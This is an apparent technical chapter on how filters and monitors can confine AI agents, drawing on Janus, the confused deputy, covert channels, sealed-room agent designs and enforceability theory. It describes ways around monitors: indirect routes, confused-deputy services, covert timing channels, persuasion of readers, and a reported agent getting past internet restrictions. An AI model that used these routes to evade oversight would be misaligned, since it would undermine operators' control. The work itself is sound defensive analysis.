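Suppose this file contains salaries, and the manager has just asked the office assistant about payroll. A filter in the harness can connect the read to that question, so it could let the assistant read salaries only when the manager has raised the subject. A filter in the kernel can restrict which programs open the file, but the kernel's record of the read includes nothing about the manager or the question.

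The kernel also handles requests from every other program on the machine. The firm's backup software may open the salary file each night, and the record of that read will look much like one left by the assistant. To tell them apart, ActPlane labels the agent's program and every program that descends from it. The sensor in the guardscope study had no such labels, so Toyoda and colleagues had to match its records to the filters' logs to work out which action caused which event.

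A filter that runs close to the model can still lack the information it needs. The policy engine inside the harness receives only the value "/data/r.txt", without the tool's name or the surrounding conversation. It could not distinguish a request to read the file from a request to delete it unless the firm wrote a separate check for each tool.

The semantic gap also makes it hard to choose where to place the filter. Coverage matters more than context if a firm wants to stop any program from sending data to unknown addresses. But if it wants the assistant to use salary data only for payroll, the filter needs the context, and the firm has to accept that a script may read the salary file by a route where that context is missing.

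### Lessons from Janus

Security researchers met many of these problems two decades earlier, when they built filters for ordinary programs. One of these, Janus, sat between a program and the kernel and allowed or refused the program's sensitive system calls. Almost everything a program does to files or the network involves a system call, so this seemed an excellent place for a filter. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described what went wrong as he and his colleagues built and rebuilt Janus.

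One mistake was to overlook indirect routes to a resource. Janus controlled the calls that open files, but a program that could not open any file could still create one by crashing, because the operating system saved the crashed program's memory to a file. Two confined programs could also work together to leak secrets if one had access to the secrets and the other had access to the network. Garfinkel also warned of "unhelpful processes", his name for programs that unwittingly gave a confined program access to things its policy did not allow, such as a background service that looked up user accounts for other programs.

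Janus also kept its own record of the program it was monitoring, such as which protocol each of the program's connections used. The program could rearrange its connections in a way the developers had not considered, which made the record wrong and led Janus to approve something its policy prohibited. Experienced Unix programmers had written this part of Janus and several other people had reviewed the code, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The better solution was to get the current facts from the kernel. An agent filter that relies on a running summary of past actions carries the same risk, because the summary will be missing any action that never reached the filter.

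Refusing more calls did not necessarily close a gap. Janus had trouble with symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files. The developers considered a rule against creating certain links, then one against creating or renaming any link, and then one against opening files through links. Each rule blocked more legitimate activity than the last, but a link could still lead to a forbidden file. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding parts of the interface probably could not, on its own, solve the problem in general.

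Janus had more success with the gap between check and use. It copied the details of a request into the kernel's memory, where the program could not alter them, and the kernel then used the copy that Janus had checked. This copying took about a quarter of the code in Janus's kernel component, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. The method did not solve every such problem, and Janus still could not safely support programs that run several threads (parallel strands of work that share memory).

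A refusal could even make the system less secure. Some programs start with full privileges and then ask the operating system to remove most of them. If a filter refused that request, a program that didn't check whether the request had succeeded would keep running with full privileges. Garfinkel found this weakness in several common programs, and advised developers of filters to allow requests that reduce privileges or to stop the program. Similarly, if the office assistant tried to revoke an old password and an agent filter blocked all password changes, the old password would keep working.

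Garfinkel also questioned whether the system call was the best place for a filter, and pointed to a new set of security hooks that Linux was about to adopt. ActPlane now uses such hooks to refuse an operation before it happens. It can also end a program just after a forbidden operation, which prevents further harm but does not undo the operation. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) still addresses the pitfalls of the older technique, intercepting system calls, 22 years after Garfinkel's paper.

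### The confused deputy

The account-lookup service in Garfinkel's example belongs to a wider class of problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the company had given it permission to write files in its home directory.

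The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and allowed the write. The company lost its billing information.

The check ran and applied the permissions correctly, so complete mediation alone would not have prevented the loss. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company but no way to specify which to use. He called it a confused deputy because it acted for one party with authority it had received from another.

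He considered having the compiler check the file name, but found no workable rule. The compiler's code was older than the directory, the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write to it. The code was correct when its developers wrote it, and became unsafe only when the company gave the compiler a new permission.

An agent can use a service's authority in the same way. Suppose the office assistant has no access to the salary file but may request reports from the firm's accounting service. The service can read the file and answers anyone allowed to request a report, so the assistant can get salary data by requesting the right report. A filter on the assistant records only a permitted request to a permitted service, because the forbidden read takes place inside the service. If the firm later gives the service access to its legal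 files, the assistant may gain access to those too, without any change to the assistant or its filter.

The agent itself can be the confused deputy. *Kairos* uses the term for an agent that follows planted instructions while staying within the authority its user gave it.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and the compiler would use its own capability only for its statistics. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. Similarly, the office assistant's accounting service would have to use the assistant's permissions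 whenever it prepares a report at the assistant's request. This requires a change to the service that no adjustment to the assistant's filter can replace.

### Closing the routes

A common response is to block the network by default and allow connections only to listed addresses. The block requires no analysis of what the agent is doing, and it applies to scripts as well as tool calls. In the guardscope runs, the kernel record confirmed that it stopped both direct network connections in the workload. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of how well agent frameworks enforce their own controls, notes that emails, payments and similar actions take effect over the network, so complete control of the network covers them. Actions that take effect through files or shared memory need additional controls.

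Some products filter only some of an agent's actions. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, or programs that start while the agent's environment is being set up. GitHub says the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes another product, which restricts the addresses an agent can reach but leaves it full access to the files in its container, the isolated environment in which it runs.

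The list of permitted addresses is a weakness too. An agent that writes software must download other people's software, so GitHub's default list includes package registries for more than ten programming languages, along with container registries and other services. Any service on such a list could become a confused deputy if it forwards requests or data elsewhere. A permitted connection may also serve as a covert channel. The news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

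Combining layers is a better reply if the layers cover different paths, as a filter in the harness and another in the kernel do. Two filters on the same tool calls mostly duplicate each other's work. The ActPlane paper reports a slowdown of between 1.9% and 8.4%, which seems acceptable. Making the two sets of rules agree is harder. If the harness allows "run tidy" and the kernel then refuses one of the file deletions it involves, the job may stop halfway.

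*Stop Means Stop* recommends enforcement by the operating system wherever it is available, and ranks wrappers last. A wrapper is code that a developer puts around a tool so that calls to it go through the filter. If the developer forgets to wrap even one tool, the agent can use that tool to get around the filter. The paper suggests pairing wrappers with a program that scans the code for unwrapped tools. Operating-system enforcement doesn't depend on the developer remembering to wrap each tool, but the guardscope results show that it does depend on the hooks.

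A firm can also limit the harm from paths it has failed to find by restricting what the office assistant's account can access. If the account cannot read the salary file, neither can any program that runs under it. But the accounting service could still read the file and send the assistant its contents. The firm would therefore have to review the permissions of every service the assistant can ask for help, together with the assistant's own, and repeat the review whenever it gives a service access to something new.

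## Can an agent affect the world without using its interface at all?

Every program affects the machine it runs on and the people who read its output. If the office assistant spends ten minutes on a large spreadsheet, the firm's other programs slow down. The filter doesn't check this slowdown because the assistant never proposed it as an action. Restricting the assistant's account would not prevent this either, because slowing a machine takes no special permission. Most such effects are trivial. They become a security problem when someone can use them to pass on information, and a wider problem when a person acts on what the agent has written.

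### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. A firm might give its accounts to someone else's tax program. If the program miscalculates the tax, the wrong figures are evidence of the error, but a leak of the accounts generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A solution has to work for any program, including one written to leak, although it may stop some honest programs from working.

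He listed the ways he could think of for data to escape and sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels are places the operating system maintains where the program can leave something for an outsider to find. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to send. Covert channels are things nobody intended to carry information at all. The table gives some of his examples, with equivalents for the office assistant.

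| Kind of channel | Lampson's examples | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file, or the lock that shows a file is in use | The name of a draft in a shared folder |
| Legitimate | The bill for using the program | The wording of an approved email |
| Covert | The program's effect on the speed of the system | The time it takes to reply |

The bill is the simplest case. The program's owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode information in the amount. A filter that inspected the bill would see nothing unusual. Lampson estimated that a strict format could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

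The safest rule he considered was total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because it would rule out even innocent-looking requests to the operating system, since these can leak information. A weaker rule lets the program call others that are trusted or also confined. For the remaining channels, he proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into them. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list. The operating system could also slow the program down or add pointless disk reads until its effect on the system matched what the customer had specified.

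All of this assumes that a confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next, which is not true of an agent with a memory feature. It also assumes a complete list of channels, but Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### How much can leak

Lampson's cheaper alternative, for a customer who can accept some leakage, was to limit the capacity of the covert channels. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A channel of one bit a second sounds negligible, but over a day it carries

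60 × 60 × 24 = 86,400 bits = 10,800 bytes,

which is roughly 1,800 words of English. A 256-bit encryption key would get out in a little over four minutes. A customer database of one gigabyte would take about 250 years. The same limit therefore protects the database fairly well and the key hardly at all.

Noise slows a channel without closing it. Suppose the receiver misreads each signal with probability p. Information theory gives the capacity per signal as

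C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the receiver is wrong 10% of the time, C is about 0.53, which leaves about 46,000 bits a day. If the receiver is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, C falls to about 0.007. That still leaves about 620 bits a day, enough to leak the key in ten hours with ideal coding. The capacity reaches zero only when p is exactly one half. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get information through as long as the program has any effect on the system, however small.

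This is why security engineers usually measure and limit covert channels and rarely claim to have removed them. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly, so there is often no bug to fix. Programs that share a machine affect each other's speed. Preventing that entirely would mean giving each program a fixed share of the machine's time, whether or not the program needed it. Most firms would rather accept some slow leakage of information than pay for hardware that sits idle so much of the time.

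A firm can apply the same arithmetic to its agents. If the assistant may send an outside supplier only one message an hour, always on the hour, chosen from 16 standard sentences, then each message carries at most 4 bits and the channel at most 96 bits a day. The actual leak may be smaller, since it also needs someone at the other end who knows what to look for. The limit holds whatever the assistant intends, and nobody has to recognise a suspicious message, but the assistant can't write an ordinary letter under these rules.

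### The evolved radio

Anyone who sets such limits has to know which channels exist. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that used a channel nobody had listed.

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but he wanted to use ten transistors and nothing else. He left the design to an evolutionary algorithm, which generated candidate wirings at random and bred new ones from those that scored best. A board of programmable switches turned each candidate into a real circuit, and a computer measured the output. Circuits scored higher for a strong signal, a steady frequency and closeness to the target. A strong signal earned points even if it was only noise, because networks of transistors hardly ever start to oscillate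 by chance and the search needed something to build on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, they found no stable oscillation. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement, long enough to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch, whose very high resistance made the circuit sensitive to faint signals.

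Nobody had listed radio as an input because, to a designer, an open switch is disconnected and a metal track merely joins two components. The researchers found other unlisted connections. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it had become part of the circuit. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit and would have left out the computers in the room.

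A filter's list of actions is also a specification written in advance. The experiment shows that a search which rewards only results can exploit any physical effect that improves them, including effects missing from the designers' description of the device. The search didn't understand radio and wasn't trying to evade anyone. However, the experiment is evidence only about inputs, because the circuits received signals and the researchers didn't report that the circuits sent any.

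We can infer little about present language models from the experiment. Bird and Layzell name three conditions for a device to develop a new sense: it must be in the physical world, and its parts must have no fixed function and be sensitive to many features of their surroundings. The chips that run a language model are in the physical world, but engineers design them to force each signal to one of two levels, so that small disturbances make no difference. Training also adjusts numbers that operators can copy to many machines, and a trick that relied on the wiring of one machine would probably fail on another. The evolved oscillators were fragile in this way, and their frequency changed by as much as 30% when the researchers swapped in nominally identical transistors. For an agent with a command line, unchecked software paths are a more immediate concern than stray radio waves.

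### Words that people act on

Outside its tool calls, a language model most obviously affects the world through the people who read its replies. Suppose the manager asks the office assistant which account a supplier uses, and the assistant replies with a fraudster's account number. She then makes the payment herself through the bank's website, so the filter on the assistant's payments has nothing to check. In Lampson's terms, the reply is a legitimate channel. The firm can't close this channel, because it uses the assistant to get answers that people will act on.

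The manager in this example only needs to trust a number. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much text conversations can change people's opinions and behaviour. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

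The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, for example, were paid to research their topics for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They had helped choose the topics, and all of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how many points each group moved participants relative to the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

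| Human persuaders | Shift achieved | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead over a group of specially coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation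 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Lampson's idea of limiting a channel therefore applies to persuasion too, up to a point. Making the AI's replies shorter and slower removed its advantage over skilled people, but the restricted models still moved participants nearly ten points, about as far as the coached debaters did.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

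These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Even temporary persuasion can harm a firm, because a manager who has been persuaded to send money doesn't get it back when she later changes her mind.

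The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results don't show that an agent will try to manipulate the people it works for. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with only £1 at stake. A manager who knows her supplier may be harder to persuade, or easier, because she has reason to trust her own firm's assistant and may not expect it to try to change her mind.

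A firm could have the filter treat each reply as an action, but the filter would then need to recognise harmful replies. In the political experiments, the models were instructed to persuade by providing information, so a persuasive message could look much like a helpful answer. The filter also might not find signs that the agent had tailored its message to the reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether tailoring makes messages much more persuasive. Checking replies against a reliable address book would catch the false account number, but a reply can also mislead by selecting true facts. The person who approves the agent's commands faces the same difficulty, because they often read the agent's own account of those commands.

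### Sealing the room

If a reader can carry an agent's influence into the world, one response is to confine the reader too. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes putting the computer and a human operator in a sealed room. The agent, a reinforcement learner, prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Their interaction is divided into episodes. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends first, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

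The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Anything it caused outside the room would happen after the door opened, when that episode's rewards were already fixed, so it has nothing to gain from outside power. The design tries to remove the agent's reason for sending a dangerous message, so nobody has to recognise one, as they would with a filter.

The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. He types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues reached this design by listing the ways physics allows information to cross space: waves through matter, pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves. They also considered whether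 the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and noted that a person stops about one every few years. A list based on physics is much shorter than a list of everything a computer system might do, and harder to get wrong. It still depends on assumptions, including that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes.

The agent must also understand its situation correctly, but its experience may fit more than one explanation. Its reward has always matched both what the operator typed and the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that took the stored number to be the real reward might try to trick the operator into having someone alter that number after he left. To discourage such theories, Cohen and colleagues penalise those that need a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional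 to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is one half, each extra cell halves the weight.

They call a theory benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their main safety result is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent uses only benign theories) → 1.

The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the theories the agent considers, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that every theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one. The last assumption is plausible, since keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than keeping track of the room alone. But the evidence for it is thin, and consists mainly of a comparison of game-playing programs in which those for larger environments tended to use larger networks.

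The guarantee covers only the agent's eventual behavior, so it doesn't limit what the agent might do in earlier episodes, when its theories may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues answer informally that the agent should learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. The agent is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a later paper on the same design (2021), still offers only informal claims about the early period and describes the agent as impractical.

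The operator is another weakness. An agent that wants reward from him has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but consider it safe because people can keep experimenting. If an answer turns out to be faulty, the operators can use a later episode to ask for the best argument against the next answer. That works for mistakes that people discover before they do lasting damage. Blackmail worries them more, since the agent could threaten harm outside unless the operator rewards it. They reply that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing once he leaves, because the agent can act outside only through him.

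This reply requires an operator who can read the agent's messages for a whole episode and then ignore them. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that an operator can do this, although changing a stranger's view of a policy is much easier than controlling what he does. Even if the agent wants nothing outside the room, the operator carries its words out with him, and they may have side effects that the agent had no reason to seek or avoid. The room also rules out most of what firms want from agents, such as paying invoices rather than only advising on them.

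### An agent outside its world

The proof for the sealed room treats the agent's text as its only means of affecting anything during an episode. Theories of rational agents make this kind of assumption routinely. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. In each of them, the percept at time t depends only on the actions so far:

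e_t = E(a₁, a₂, …, a_t).

Nothing else about the agent appears in the function. In this model, two agents that choose the same actions have the same effect on the world, even if one decides in a second and the other takes an hour and overheats the building. A filter that checks every action a would therefore satisfy complete mediation by definition.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent "dualistic" if it interacts with the world only through well-defined inputs and outputs. Its example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only through the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of the world and is too small to hold a complete model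 of it. She also has no well-defined inputs and outputs. If the world contains copies of her, for example, it is unclear whether her decision controls one body or several.

Any real AI system is, like Emmy, part of the world it acts on. It runs on a chip that draws power, shares a machine with other programs, and may run as many copies at once. The function E leaves out some of the system's effects, such as Lampson's covert channels. A model can also leave out inputs, as the designer's model did with the signal the evolved radio relied on.

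Theorists still have good reasons to treat the agent as outside the world. Such an agent can compare its options by asking what the function would return for each. If an agent is part of the world, though, it may be able to predict its own choice. Once it is certain that it will take one option, every other option has probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected result of another option divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant present this as an open problem.

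Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make some progress in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict, and prove that for some sequences of actions this agent fails to learn even an environment that just copies each action back. A standard correction to its probabilities fixes this for deterministic environments. They also discuss a model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the world's computation. This model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

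A filter's designer can make a practical compromise by counting more things as part of the action. If the action includes the time and length of a reply as well as its text, the filter can hold every reply until the next full minute and pad it to a standard length. This narrows two channels that a filter on the text alone would leave open. But the designer has to think of each channel and handle it separately, and each fix makes the system somewhat slower or less convenient.

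## Which rules can no filter enforce, even if it sees every action?

Suppose the firm has closed every gap described so far, so that all of the office assistant's effects pass through the filter with accurate labels and nothing leaks through timing or stray signals. The filter still cannot enforce some rules, because it has to decide on each action before anyone knows what will happen next, and often it can do little except refuse.

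The manager might set two rules, "send nothing after I revoke your access" and "every payment must eventually get a confirmation". A confirmation is an entry that the assistant makes in the firm's ledger. A filter that can only allow or block actions can enforce the first rule but not the second.

### Safety and liveness

The assistant breaks the access rule at an identifiable moment, when it sends its first message after the manager revokes access. Nothing it does later can undo the breach. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property. The payment rule is different because a payment without confirmation today may get one tomorrow. It is a liveness property, a rule that something must eventually happen.

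Let P be the set of runs that a rule permits, where a run is a finite or infinite sequence of actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the standard definitions, which in words are:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite history has at least one continuation in P.

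"Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with danger. "Never send email in green type" is a safety property, while "every emergency call eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Many rules are neither, but each of those combines a safety property with a liveness property. A firm can therefore often use a filter to enforce the safety part and look for another way to ensure the liveness part.

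### What a monitor can achieve by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before any step that would break them. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating system protections work this way.

Schneider's argument relies on the limits of the monitor's information. The monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. It cannot see future steps, and the program might halt at any moment, so it must forbid any unacceptable history, even if a later step would have put things right. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it would never act. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties.

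The access rule needs a monitor with just two states. It starts in "access granted" and moves to "access revoked" when the manager withdraws access. In the second state, it ends the run if the assistant tries to send and accepts any other step. In Schneider's example, which has the same structure, a program may not send messages after it has read a file.

This kind of monitor fails to enforce the payment rule at the first payment. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever follows, the assistant has broken the rule and the money has already been sent. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped a run in which the confirmation would have come a minute later. The two runs are identical when the monitor decides, so it must treat them the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

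A filter that blocked every payment would satisfy the rule, because no payment would lack a confirmation. Theorists exclude this solution by requiring a filter to be sound, meaning that no run it lets through breaks the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs alone. The impossibility applies only to filters that must be both.

A firm can give up some transparency by choosing a stricter rule that is a safety property. For example, "make no payment while an earlier one lacks a confirmation" would leave at most one payment unconfirmed at any time, but one troublesome invoice could delay all the others. Schneider describes a similar rule for a seller, who may do nothing except provide the service once a customer has paid. The seller can still obey this rule by doing nothing, so the customer may pay and never receive the service.

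Schneider's monitor ends the whole run, whereas a filter today usually refuses one action and lets the agent try another. He also considered this milder response and concluded that adding it as an option would not make more rules enforceable.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues studied the edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert its own. When the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor reports success but holds the payment in a queue. If the assistant then enters the confirmation, the monitor releases both in their original order. If the confirmation never comes, no money leaves the firm. The rule holds either way, and a compliant run is unchanged except for the delay. Databases do something similar when they record a group of intended changes separately and apply them only once the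 group is complete.

This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run obeys a renewal property exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the run so far obeys it. The monitor can empty its queue at each of those points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

The payment rule is a renewal property only if one confirmation can cover all the payments before it. Ray uses this version of the rule as his example of something that an edit automaton can enforce and an ordinary filter cannot. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the payments can overlap:

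pay₁, pay₂, confirm₁, pay₃, confirm₂, pay₄, confirm₃, …

Every payment in this run is eventually confirmed, but after the first step at least one is always awaiting confirmation. A monitor that held back actions until no payments were outstanding would therefore never release any. Ligatti and colleagues found this problem with a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the firm doesn't mind what order its suppliers are paid in, the monitor could release each payment together with its confirmation, but someone would have to decide which changes of order are harmless.

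Holding an action back also fails if the next step depends on a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. Likewise, if the manager wanted a receipt from the supplier instead of an entry in the ledger, the monitor could not hold the payment until the receipt arrived, because the supplier issues it only after being paid. Delay also changes the meaning of some actions, such as an order to buy shares at the current price. And a monitor can insert an action only if it can carry it out, which may require a secret key.

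Even when nobody outside is involved, the agent may need the result of its action. For example, it might quote the bank's reference number for a payment in its next email, but a monitor that has held the payment back has no number to return. The original models of edit automata left out such results. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, analysed monitors that must return a result for every action and found that they can still enforce all safety properties and some liveness properties, so delay remains useful under this more realistic assumption.

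Limited memory also restricts which rules a filter can enforce. An edit automaton can in theory have infinitely many states, but *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper about the computers that run industrial machinery, cites a proof that edit automata with a fixed number of states can enforce only some of the "regular" properties, which are the rules that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check.

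### Secrecy compares one run with another

Schneider's argument began with rules that each run satisfies or violates by itself, and secrecy is not such a rule. Suppose the assistant's messages should reveal nothing to outsiders about the director's salary. Two versions of the assistant, A and B, have read the salary file, and each writes to a supplier to suggest a meeting day.

| | Director earns £80,000 | Director earns £120,000 |
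|---|---|---|
| Version A suggests | Monday | Monday |
| Version B suggests | Tuesday | Monday |

Version A keeps the secret, because its message is the same whatever the director earns. Version B reveals whether the salary is high to anyone who knows how it chooses the day. But if the director earns £120,000, the filter receives exactly the same run from both, so it has to give both the same verdict, even though only B leaks. They differ in what they would have written if the salary had been lower, and that run never took place.

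Michael Clarkson and Schneider later called rules about sets of runs hyperproperties. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that monitors cannot in general enforce policies that require examining several runs. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring the encryption keys a program uses over all its runs to be evenly spread over the possible keys. No single key breaks that rule. A ban on discrimination can have the same form. To tell whether the assistant rejected a job applicant because of her sex, we must ask what it would have done with the same application from a man.

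Blocking can even create a leak. Schneider observed that a system may satisfy a secrecy policy when all its runs are possible but violate it once some are removed. For example, the assistant might pick the meeting day at random, which reveals nothing. If a faulty filter blocked "Tuesday" whenever the salary was high, a message that said "Tuesday" would show that the salary was low. Removing runs never violates a safety property.

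In practice, filters protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. The rule "send nothing after reading the salary file" stops both versions of the assistant, as long as it covers every way of sending. It also stops every harmless message the assistant would have sent afterwards. Schneider acknowledges that such rules imply secrecy but are not equivalent to it.

A firm could partly avoid this drawback by running a second copy of the assistant that has no access to the salary file, and letting only that copy write to outsiders. Its messages cannot depend on the file unless the information reaches it some other way, such as through a memory the two copies share. The firm is then relying on restricted access rather than on the filter to prevent the leak. But the second copy could not write a letter that properly requires salary data, such as one to the firm's pension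 provider.

Another option is to analyse the program before it runs. Schneider excluded compilers and theorem-provers from his result because they can analyse all of a program's possible runs. Such analysis might show whether a small script's output depends on the salary, but nobody can yet analyse a large language model this way.

### Events that a filter can only observe

Some safety properties cannot be enforced by any filter. "Answer every customer's data request within three days" is a safety property because a missed deadline cannot be undone. But the rule is broken when time passes without an answer, and no filter can stop time from passing.

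The theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. The paper's main example of the second kind is a clock tick. It also mentions administrative changes, such as assigning a new permission, which most systems can observe but not prevent.

One example rule forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can enforce the rule by counting the ticks and refusing logins until enough have passed. The access rule works the same way, because the filter doesn't need to control the manager's decision to revoke access, only the messages that come afterwards.

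The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies, because the delivery could come before the fourth tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the run breaks the rule. The monitor could not have prevented this, because it cannot refuse a tick and the program had proposed no action for it to refuse.

Basin and colleagues therefore tighten the definition of safety. Every run that breaks the rule must reach a point where compliance becomes impossible, and the monitor must be able to prevent the event at that point. The login rule passes this test and the delivery rule fails it, because the monitor can prevent a login but not a tick.

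Schneider had already noticed the difficulty with a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. If the limit counts the program's steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the limit. This technically satisfies the rule, but the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

Many omissions have this structure. If the assistant forgets to run the payroll, the harm comes when payday passes. A timer outside the agent can help by alerting the manager before then. The firm could also arrange for the bank to pay last month's salaries automatically if the assistant has not run the payroll by the 25th. In edit automata terms, this inserts an action on the agent's behalf. It works for payroll because someone can choose a reasonable default in advance. No default letter would suit a customer with an unusual complaint, and a filter would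 need to be able to do the assistant's job to write a good one.

### An exact boundary for agent filters

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, applies this older theory to AI agents. His filter cannot take back an action once it has allowed it. At every step, it receives correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. He proves that such a filter can enforce a rule, without disturbing compliant runs, exactly when two conditions hold:

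- The rule is a safety property.
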